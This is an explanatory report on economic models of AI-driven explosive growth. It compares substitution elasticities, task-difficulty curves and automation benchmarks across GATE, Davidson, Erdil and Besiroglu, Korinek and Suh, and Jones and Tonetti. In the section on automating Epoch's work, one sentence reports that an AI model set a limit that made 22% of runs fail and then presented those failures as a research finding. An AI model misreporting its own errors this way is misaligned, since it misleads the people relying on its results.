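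Growth can still be very fast before those limits bind. At 30% growth a year, an economy would take 16 years to complete the 72-fold rise that automating 95% of tasks can allow at σ = 0.3. Permanent human tasks thus rule out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but growth could still be explosive by Davidson's threshold for a decade or more if automation and machine-building both move fast enough.

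## How fast the automated share rises: assumptions about task difficulty

How quickly machines could take over the remaining tasks depends on how hard those tasks are. To convert gains in computing power and algorithms into an automated share, f, economists have to assume how difficulty varies across tasks. A modest improvement in AI would automate nearly everything if most tasks lie just beyond what AI can do today, but only a few more tasks if difficulty varies widely. This assumption can change projected growth as much as σ does.

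### A straight line in the logarithm of compute

*GATE* ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI system that can do them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step by a computer.

Up to some threshold, f stays at its starting value, f₀. Beyond it, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same number of percentage points until machines can do everything:

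f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (tenfold increases since the threshold) / (FLOP gap)

The FLOP gap is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the threshold and full automation. GATE takes the concept from Davidson's 2023 model, in which users set the effective compute needed for 20% and for 100% automation.

Suppose machines do 20% of tasks today, full automation takes a billion times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Full automation then arrives in nine years whatever the gap, but the path there varies a lot:

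| Year | Automated share, gap of 3 | Automated share, gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 47% |
| 6 | 20% | 73% |
| 7 | 47% | 82% |
| 8 | 73% | 91% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

With the narrow gap, machines automate no new tasks during the first six years of rapid AI progress, then take over the remaining 80% of tasks in the next three. With the wide gap, the automated share starts rising immediately, by about nine percentage points a year. If it started rising immediately in both cases, full automation would take three years with the narrow gap and nine with the wide one.

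On either line, each halving of the share of tasks left to people takes less time than the one before. With the wide gap, the share takes 4.5 years to fall from 80% to 40% and 2.25 years to fall from 40% to 20%, and it reaches zero on a definite date. Explosive growth requires this pattern when σ is below one. In GATE, the pattern comes from the choice of function, which the paper describes as a simple form chosen for tractability.

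GATE sets the starting automated share, f₀, so that spending on computing as a share of GDP in the model matches the actual share, rather than by counting tasks. It does this with σ and the other inputs at their default values. Because σ links the automated share to the cost share, a different default σ would give a different f₀.

GATE also separates whether AI can do a task from how much of it AI can do. In the model, the computing power needed to run an AI system rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. AI can do some tasks slightly beyond its training, but only by using extra computing power each time. A newly automated task may therefore have few "digital workers" at first, and its output may stay scarce for a while.

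### Bounded and unbounded difficulty

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) compares a world in which AI can eventually do even the hardest human task with one in which a harder task always remains. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.

They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, grading problem sets and reading students' faces. Each task's difficulty is the amount of computation a machine needs for it, which may differ greatly from how hard it feels to a person. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. The difficulty of the hardest task that machines can do rises exponentially, in line with trends in computing.

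The argument for a limit on task difficulty is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. For this bounded case, Korinek and Suh assume, as GATE does, that the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. For the unbounded case, they use a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail of ever harder tasks. Machines then take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain.

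All four scenarios use σ = 0.5 and start with machines doing 61% of tasks, a figure chosen to reproduce labour's share of income.

| Scenario | Task difficulty | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
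| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A mixture | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

Output grows about 2% a year in the business-as-usual scenario and eventually 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. Since σ is the same in all three, the whole difference in growth comes from task difficulty and the pace of automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, also calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between them.

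The 18% growth rate under full automation depends on assumptions about capital and investment rather than on σ. Korinek and Suh assume that each year a unit of capital produces half a unit of output and 10% of capital wears out. By their formula, people would then invest 56% of output. If they invested only 25%, growth would be 2.5% a year, barely above business as usual. The model leaves out improvements in general technology, which would raise these rates over time.

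Growth can be fast even with a thick tail, because the pace of automation also depends on how fast AI improves. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If AI capability grew nine times as fast, they would take over 9% a year, and output would grow by 18% a year, as in the AGI scenarios, without ever reaching full automation. Wages would rise just as fast. If automation were faster still, investment in machines would start to limit wage growth, and if machines took over more than 18% of the remaining tasks a year, wages would eventually stagnate.

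Wages collapse in the AGI scenarios because workers end up competing directly with machines. The collapse begins before full automation because automation outpaces investment in machines. In the bout-of-automation scenario, investment eventually catches up, and the long tail of difficult tasks makes labour scarce again.

Korinek and Suh take their dates for AGI from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that it was 5 to 20 years away. They use the two ends of his range. Because the dates are inputs to the model, the scenarios show what would follow from them but provide no evidence for them.

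### Tasks that are expensive to automate

People may keep doing a task because machines can't do it or because machines cost too much. The two cases look the same in data on who does what today, but they lead to very different long-run growth.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model AI that learns each task from data the economy generates by doing it. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. Automation can be rapid early on and still leave some tasks to people for a long time. For instance, people's share might halve in ten years, then take twenty years to halve again, then forty.

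In this model, though, machines could do the tasks in the tail but are too expensive to replace people. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more capital, the slow tail from the first version doesn't prevent output from becoming infinite in finite time, even when σ is well below one.

Their model also makes the automated share depend on σ. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep performing the ones that machines do badly, which generates the data machines need to improve. Capital can concentrate on what machines already do well when tasks are good substitutes, so the other tasks may never generate enough data. Low σ therefore makes bottlenecks more severe but can also lead to fuller automation. If data from one task helps machines with others, and these links span the whole economy, full automation follows at any σ. Most models set σ and the automation curve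 separately, so they leave out the effect of σ on the automated share.

Trammell and Korinek give a condition for when an expensive robot becomes worth building. If capital receives a third of income, a robot that can fully replace a worker pays off once capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. A $1 million robot would pay off once capital per worker exceeded $500,000. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, making the robot ten times as expensive delays that point by about 116 years. High costs only postpone full automation in this model, but the delay can be longer than the period any useful forecast covers.

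People would keep doing some tasks even if machines became cheaper, because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even if machines were technically able to do everything.

### Why the last few per cent matter when σ is low

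Suppose machines are so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, and that workers can move freely between tasks. On the nine-year path above, machines take over about 27% of all tasks in each three-year period. At σ = 0.5, output grows by a factor of 2.25 in the first period and 4 in the second. In the third, no tasks are left for humans and output has no upper limit. At σ = 0.3, output grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first period and 2.7 in the second.

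The near-term and later periods differ because each halving of the human share raises output by the same factor, however small that share already is. A forecast for the next few years can therefore leave out the hardest tasks, but a forecast for later years depends mostly on them when σ is low.

### Very fast growth without full automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post, accepts that people will keep doing some tasks. Regulators may protect these tasks from automation. For example, state bar associations threatened the startup DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have an AI system feed lines to a lawyer in court. Customers may also prefer people. Expensive buildings employ doormen, for instance, although automatic doors are common. The post argues that growth could still be extremely fast for decades before the remaining tasks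 slow it down.

To test this, the post puts a ceiling on the automated share in Davidson's 2023 model. The post doesn't vary σ, so the last two columns below add a check using the formula for automation with reallocated workers. They show the most that automation alone could raise output if machines became infinitely productive, starting from an economy in which people do everything.

| Ceiling on automated share | Peak growth a year in the post | Years of double-digit growth in the post | Largest rise at σ = 0.3 | Largest rise at σ = 0.5 |
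|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 47 | 72-fold | 400-fold |
| 80% | 44% | 14 | 10-fold | 25-fold |
| 60% | 23% | 10 | 3.7-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 40% | 12% | 5 | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 20% | 6% | 0 | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

The result for the 95% ceiling can't fully hold at σ = 0.3. Growing at 10% a year for 47 years would multiply output 88-fold, more than the 72-fold increase that automation allows, and the post's growth rates are well above 10% for part of that time. Better technology in the remaining tasks or a larger population would have to supply the rest of the growth.

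The broader argument still holds, at least for high ceilings. At σ = 0.3, 30% growth could last almost nine years with an 80% ceiling, five years with a 60% ceiling, and less than three years with a 40% ceiling. Partial automation limited to 40% could therefore produce a short boom at most.

Annual growth depends on how long the rise takes. A 72-fold rise averages 53% growth a year over ten years, but only 15% over thirty. The 72-fold rise also requires machines far more than ten times as productive as the workers they replace.

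The post also models a long tail of difficult tasks in place of a ceiling. When 10% of tasks need extra compute, growth peaks at about 60% a year, whether those tasks need a thousand or a billion times more. The longer tail mainly delays full automation, from 6 years after growth reaches double digits to 15. Putting 30% of tasks in the longer tail lowers peak growth to 35% a year. In these runs, growth sometimes peaks before full automation, while machines are taking over the easier tasks.

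### How much real work AI completes

The most direct measurements so far come from freelance work done on a computer. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, and an AI system has to complete each one from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which reviewers judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

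The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the new record. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the next two models scored 8.3% and 6.3%. It also reports that the newer models worked with a second AI agent that checked their work and sent it back for corrections, and that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project while the others could spend $50. Some of the increase may therefore come from better tools and larger budgets. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

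Tests at Epoch AI show how much the automated share depends on what counts as a task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the organisation's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded it as they would grade an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the individual requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

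Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making a basic chart. It usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the standard for employees.

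The automated share of this work could be 65% or close to zero, depending on whether a task is an individual requirement or a whole assignment. Korinek and Suh's tasks are much smaller than a typical assignment, so individual requirements may be closer to the tasks in their model. However, firms can only hand over an assignment completely if AI gets all of it right. If an assignment has ten steps and AI does each one correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors, it completes the whole assignment about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90%. Steady progress on small tasks could therefore produce a long period of failed assignments followed by a rapid rise in completed ones, much as a narrow FLOP gap would.

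None of these tests covers the whole economy. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only part of most jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, test fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leave out government and real estate. They add that for many tasks Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth. A score on their test therefore can't be used as an economy-wide f.

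Even a generous reading of the freelance results implies a modest effect on output so far. Suppose AI could do 16% of all cognitive work for free. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the work AI took over would have a cost share of about 5%. If displaced workers stayed idle, output would rise by 2.4% at σ = 0.3 and by 5.6% at σ = 0.5.

### Estimating the curve from early data

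The freelance results show rapid progress through the easier projects, but they are consistent with very different forecasts. The automation rate will reach 100% about four years after July 2026 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points, or about eight months after July 2026 if it keeps multiplying at the same rate. It could also level off well before 100%.

More data points would help distinguish the first two possibilities but would do little to reveal a ceiling near the top. If two S-shaped curves start at 5% and initially grow at the same rate, but one levels off at 100% and the other at 95%, they stay close together for most of the rise. When the first reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, the second is at 19.9%, 49% and about 77%. Current measurements of the automated share are far too imprecise to detect such gaps. In the post's experiment, the share rises in a straight line and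 stops at 95%, so its path is identical to one without a ceiling until it reaches that level.

GATE has an optional setting in which investors don't know how much compute full automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see the results. Uncertainty can make them invest less, which slows automation. But they know the general shape of the curve relating compute to automation, which makes their problem easier than the one real investors face.

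Evidence about the tail has to come from the hardest tasks, and it isn't obvious which those are. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took a professional did not predict whether AI could complete it, so how long a project takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

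## Substitution values in models that project explosive growth

Models that project explosive growth usually assume that AI will eventually do even the hardest tasks, so growth can be explosive even when tasks are complements. Most of their values for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, lie between 0.45 and 0.87. At these values, a shortage of human work can hold back output until machines take over the last tasks.

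The similar values in the table are not independent estimates, because much of this work comes from a small group of people. Davidson followed his 2021 report with *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which models how quickly AI might go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Staff at Epoch AI programmed the model. Erdil and Besiroglu, both at Epoch AI, published their review the same year. According to Epoch AI, Erdil then initiated GATE and Besiroglu coordinated it. The review's range for σ and GATE's default come from the same work on the US economy, by Knoblach and colleagues.

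| Model | Where the elasticity applies | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Main argument assumes AI can replace labour | No value needed |
| Davidson, 2023 | Between cognitive tasks | 0.67 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Between cognitive work and capital, in production | About 0.66 (implied) |
| Davidson, 2023 | Between cognitive work and capital, in hardware research | About 0.83 (implied) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Between all tasks | 0.45 to 0.87, with 0.5 in the main example |
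| *GATE*, 2025 | Between labour tasks | 0.61 by default, 0.17 to 0.83 allowed |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Between labour, capital and land | 1 (fixed) |

### Davidson's reports of 2021 and 2023

In a 2021 report, Davidson argues mainly that AI could let capital do the work of labour, which would restore the old feedback between output, inputs and ideas. If machines can replace people in every task, no human tasks remain to hold back output, so the argument doesn't depend on a value for σ. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

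The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces the projections of Davidson, and those of Erdil and Besiroglu, to the "AK" model, in which output is proportional to capital. The essay also predicts a step change in the pace of progress, but its forecast differs from theirs by orders of magnitude. The AK label fits Davidson's 2021 argument fairly well, but it fits his 2023 model less well because bottlenecks play a large part in that model.

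According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the 2023 model has three CES functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ about 0.67. He calls the evidence for his view of these bottlenecks only "weakly-relevant".

Davidson uses the formula given earlier for automation with free movement of workers. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks, output rises eightfold at his σ, but only 2.7-fold at the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. If AI takes over three quarters of tasks, output can rise at most 64-fold and about 7-fold, respectively.

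That formula leaves out capital. In the full model, a fixed fraction of tasks can be done only by machines and equipment, not by people or AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the GDP figure at about fourfold.

The formula for a single wave of automation converts these guesses into elasticities of substitution (σ). If capital receives 40% of spending, a sixfold ceiling implies a σ of 0.66 between cognitive work and capital, and a fourfold ceiling implies 0.60. The hundredfold ceiling for hardware research implies 0.83 if capital's share is the same there. Davidson thus assumes much weaker bottlenecks in hardware research than in the production of goods. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of capital.

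With Davidson's best guesses for every input, AI takes about five years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. When he draws the inputs at random from their ranges, the median is about three years, and the median date for full automation of cognitive work is 2043. His median doubling times for world output imply the following growth rates:

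| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Growth in world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% a year |
| 5 | 9% a year |
| 2 | 33% a year |
| 1 | 170% a year |

Growth in this model therefore passes 30% a year before AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson warns that the growth rates are probably too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

His sensitivity tests measure how each input changes the time between two levels of AI capability, so they don't measure σ's effect on output. On his list of the seven most important inputs, the computing power needed for full automation comes first, the FLOP gap second, and the strength of bottlenecks in research sixth. Bottlenecks in the production of goods aren't on the list. Bottlenecks affect the transition time only by slowing AI's contribution to its own progress. In the best-guess run, removing that contribution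 altogether would lengthen the transition from about 5 years to about 12. The effect of bottlenecks on output can be much larger, as the gap between a 64-fold and a 7-fold rise shows.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth, and only the last one uses a value for the elasticity between tasks.

The first case is an economy in which investment can produce labour through AI. Output is then A × K^β, where A is technology and K is everything the economy can build, including AI workers. Income becomes infinite in finite time if β + λ/φ is above one. With λ/φ at 0.32, β need only exceed 0.68, so almost a third of income could go to inputs that nobody can build, such as land, without preventing the explosion.

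This result also implicitly assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else, because the model raises K to a fixed power. If the elasticity were lower, land's share of income would rise as other inputs became abundant and would eventually exceed that limit.

The second argument leaves out technological progress and depends on how fast the economy could add AI workers. It assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is now the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a common estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, an economy that saved 20% of its output would just reach the threshold.

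That result is sensitive to the cost of AI labour. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Robots would add to the cost, while better chips and software would reduce it.

The third argument, which concerns a large one-off rise in output, is the first to include bottlenecks between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula as Davidson. If machines do 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Across their range for σ, the rise varies from 66-fold at 0.45 to nearly 50 million-fold at 0.87.

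The upper figure is implausible because it requires almost unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this problem. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

They write that ρ would have to be below about −2 (σ below about one third) to block very large gains, and they consider such values probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 is just below one third, so the two pairs of authors seem to disagree about whether σ could plausibly be that low.

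The formula has no such sharp boundary, though. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, output still rises 27-fold if displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, which equals more than 12 years of 30% annual growth. Even at σ = 0, output rises tenfold if they move freely. If they stay idle, the rise at σ = 0.3 is only 2.7-fold, or less than four years of growth at that rate. In this example, the movement of workers affects output more than whether σ is slightly above or below a third.

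Erdil and Besiroglu call this argument a "worst-case scenario" for explosive growth and consider it less robust than the other two, partly because the rise could be spread over a long time. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Comparing this figure with Davidson's 30% understates how likely they consider explosive growth, because their estimate includes the chance that the necessary AI never arrives. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they warn against high confidence, citing limits on land, energy and capital and uncertainty about the pace of automation.

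### How GATE combines labour tasks, capital and land

*GATE* keeps Davidson's FLOP gap but replaces his rough assumptions about investment with a planner who chooses how much to invest. Its production function has two layers:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is total labour, K is ordinary capital and F is a fixed input such as land. A is all other technology, which GATE holds constant. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, which removes F from the equation and gives labour an exponent of 0.65.

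T is itself a CES function of the labour tasks, with people and AI as perfect substitutes within each automated task. The default ρ is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61. GATE gets this ρ by converting both ends of a measured range for the capital–labour elasticity into ρ and roughly averaging them. Users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2 but can't make σ one or higher, because the model is meant to include bottlenecks.

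GATE's outer function is Cobb–Douglas, so its elasticity is one. This makes capital a much weaker bottleneck than in Davidson's 2023 model, where unlimited AI labour with fixed capital raises GDP about sixfold. In GATE, output would have no ceiling, because each doubling of T raises it by 57% with capital fixed. There is also a tension in the calibration, because GATE uses measurements of the capital–labour elasticity to set σ between labour tasks but fixes the elasticity between its own capital and labour at one.

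### Why complementary tasks don't prevent the explosion

In GATE, enough effective compute always leads to full automation. No human task then remains scarce, so a low σ no longer limits growth.

From that point, the economy resembles the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument. Growth can be explosive by Davidson's threshold if AI workers are cheap enough, but in *GATE* it settles towards a steady rate instead of sending output to infinity. The model assumes that technology outside AI never improves and that hardware and software efficiency both have upper limits.

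A calculation from GATE's formulas shows how much σ affects the path. It uses the nine-year path described earlier, on which machines go from doing 20% of tasks to all of them at a steady pace. It again assumes that machines are so plentiful that only human tasks limit the total amount of labour, and that workers move freely. The final column gives the cost of chips that could replace one worker at every task, using GATE's default values for 2025 hardware prices and computing needs.

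| ρ | σ | Labour (T) up 10-fold | Labour (T) up 100-fold | Chips to replace one worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | Year 7.7 | Year 8.8 | $33,000 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | Year 5.4 | Year 7.5 | $4,800 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | Year 2.9 | Year 4.8 | $490 |

Full automation arrives in year nine in every row, but the gains come much earlier when σ is high. In the full model, σ can also shift the date of full automation, because higher output pays for more investment in AI.

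When tasks are poor substitutes (low σ), replacing a worker costs more because the economy can't do much less of the expensive tasks. GATE's hardest task needs a billion times as much computation as its easiest, so matching one worker takes about $1 million of chips at the hardest task and a tenth of a cent at the easiest. The highest cost in the table is 67 times the lowest, but at GATE's starting rates of improvement in chips and software, costs fall by that factor in a little over four years.

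These figures assume unlimited machine labour, unlike the full model, where the supply of chips also limits growth. That assumption is especially unrealistic if displaced workers can't move. At ρ = −5, labour would then reach ten times its starting level less than an hour before full automation. No economy could build and install the necessary machines that fast, so most of the gain would come after full automation, at whatever pace investment allowed.

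The result is very different if automation permanently stops at 95% of tasks. T could then rise to at most 28 times its starting level with ρ = −5, about 1,100 times with the default value and 17 million times with ρ = −0.2, so σ would determine how large the economy could become as well as how fast it got there. GATE has an optional uncertainty setting in which investors account for the risk of such a ceiling, but the ceiling never occurs in the model's actual path.

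GATE also approximates the range of tasks with 100 points when it adds up labour, so it can't represent a long tail within the last 1% of tasks. Much of the dispute about low σ concerns those tasks.

### What GATE leaves out and what its planner adds

In GATE, AI can improve chips and AI software, but it can't speed up research in medicine, energy or any other field. This is the model's largest omission, and it probably makes the projected growth too low. *GATE* acknowledges that it may make the estimates excessively conservative. Under many settings, including such research would produce infinite consumption, which the model's method for choosing the best investment plan can't easily handle.

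The planner has the opposite effect. It maximizes the welfare of a typical household over time, and in the standard version it knows exactly how much compute full automation requires. It also counts all the benefits of AI research, including those that a private company couldn't capture, so it invests more than a real market probably would. According to the GATE paper, this is likely to cause a substantial upward bias, and the model includes a setting that reduces the returns to research. The model also ignores shortages of training data, which could delay automation.

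Some of the model's other features slow growth. For example, the cost of expanding quickly rises much more steeply for chips than for ordinary capital, because chip factories take years to build.

Nobody has shown that these biases cancel out. Epoch AI says GATE's results aren't its forecasts, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. In its online documentation, Epoch AI uses the same production function, still holds other technology constant, and promises a more realistic treatment of productivity in future versions.

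The elasticity of one in GATE's outer function greatly affects how much a fixed supply of land limits output. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output rises 500-fold. If the elasticity between land and everything else were 0.5 instead, and land initially received 10% of spending, output could never rise more than tenfold without better ways of using land, even after AI had automated every task.

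## Substitution values in models that project slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti's model can end in full automation and infinite income, like many models that project explosive growth, but it takes much longer to get there. Their March 2026 draft sets σ at 0.3, lower than the default in any of those models. The low σ only partly explains the slow acceleration, because they also rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task, assume that machines keep improving at past rates, and assume that automation spreads no faster in research than in the rest of the economy.

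Some earlier forecasts were much lower still. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first estimate implies a total gain of less than 1% and the second a gain of about 7%. Jones and Tonetti cite both estimates but look much further ahead, using the last 70 years of automation as their guide.

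### How much past growth came from automation

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split that growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus "other" productivity growth from sources such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

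The baseline calculation starts from effective labour, which grew by 2.3% a year. ChatGPT's estimates imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating workers in fewer tasks raises effective labour by that rate divided by 1 − σ, or 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3. Subtracting this from 2.3% leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year, so the machines' lead must account for all the productivity growth. Since capital received 35% of income on average, the lead must have been about 3.6 percentage points a year.

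The finding that people hardly improved at all excludes gains from education, because the official figures count a better-educated worker as more labour. Jones and Tonetti also say that today's graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

The −0.1% figure is an upper bound on the baseline, and 3.6 points is a lower bound on the lead. These bounds hold only if machines tend to take over the tasks at which human labour is most expensive. The justification is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for machines, while the reverse is true of others, such as walking.

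In this account, automating a task does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, whereas the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti measure this gain by supposing that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, software and retail would have lost at least 50% of their productivity growth and car making 57%. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

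### What happens when the inputs change

These are the results for private business under other assumptions:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth a year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead a year, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Share of growth lost without new automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

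A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen by about 0.4% a year instead of rising by 1.2%. At σ = 0.5 the baseline is already negative, and once capital's share of income has shrunk, the machines' lead can't make up for it.

A baseline of −0.9% a year for seven decades is hard to believe. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may have got worse at their tasks, or labour and capital may increasingly have gone to the wrong uses. In their January draft, the baseline at σ = 0.75 is −4.3% a year. It seems more likely that σ and the automation rate can't both be that high.

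The assumption in the last column matters more than any change in σ. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT's estimates imply, their lead over people could be close to zero. The paper's main historical finding would then be in doubt for the economy as a whole, although machines would still lead by about 2 points in computers and retail.

The accounting can't separate an error in the automation rate from an error in σ, because almost all of its results depend on the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. An automation rate of 1.2% with σ = 0.5 would give nearly the same results as 1.7% with σ = 0.3.

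The automation rate is also the least certain input. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry, counting only tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then had it estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and averaged the answers. They had considered hiring research assistants but decided it would be too much work. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, though this won't show whether the answers are accurate.

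Bayesian Investor has a different objection, that the data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, and so contain almost no effect from recent AI. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. As evidence, he cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks. He expects physical work to follow the same pattern, but METR's measurements can't establish that.

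### A slow run and a fast run

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project growth. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, so automating production also automates research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending.

In the slow scenario, machines keep improving relative to people at the same rate as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2.0%.

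Part of that small acceleration doesn't come from AI. Because the historical baseline is so low, "other" productivity starts out falling by 0.6% a year, and in the simulation this decline gradually fades to zero. That change alone would eventually add 0.6 points to growth, slightly more than the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. The paper doesn't separate this effect from the effect of automation.

In the fast run, machine productivity throughout the economy grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, as it did in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth is already 4.2% when the run begins in 2020, so the forty years it takes to reach infinite income are more informative than the calendar date.

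The fast run is not an upper limit, although Jones and Tonetti describe the two runs as extremes. It takes from the computer industry only the difference between how fast machines and people improve. Total factor productivity in that industry grew by 12.8% a year, but much of that growth may have come from the baseline rate at which people improve, which could have been as high as 9% a year. The fast run sets this rate at 0.5% a year, as in the slow run, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection".

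In Jones's slides from May 2026, income in the slow run is 15% above trend in 2060. Growth in the fast run is 13% in 2040, up from just under 10% in the March draft. Bayesian Investor, who quotes the same 13%, gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth if nothing else changes, so other inputs have probably changed too.

### Three possibilities for the hardest tasks

Data on past automation can't show whether machines will ever do the hardest tasks, so Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three times, with the share of tasks that machines never take over set to 3%, 0% and −3%. The −3%, which isn't a literal share, represents a case in which machines have some ability at even the hardest task, so rising wages eventually make it worthwhile to automate everything.

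| Share never automated | What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth in the slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | People always do some | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
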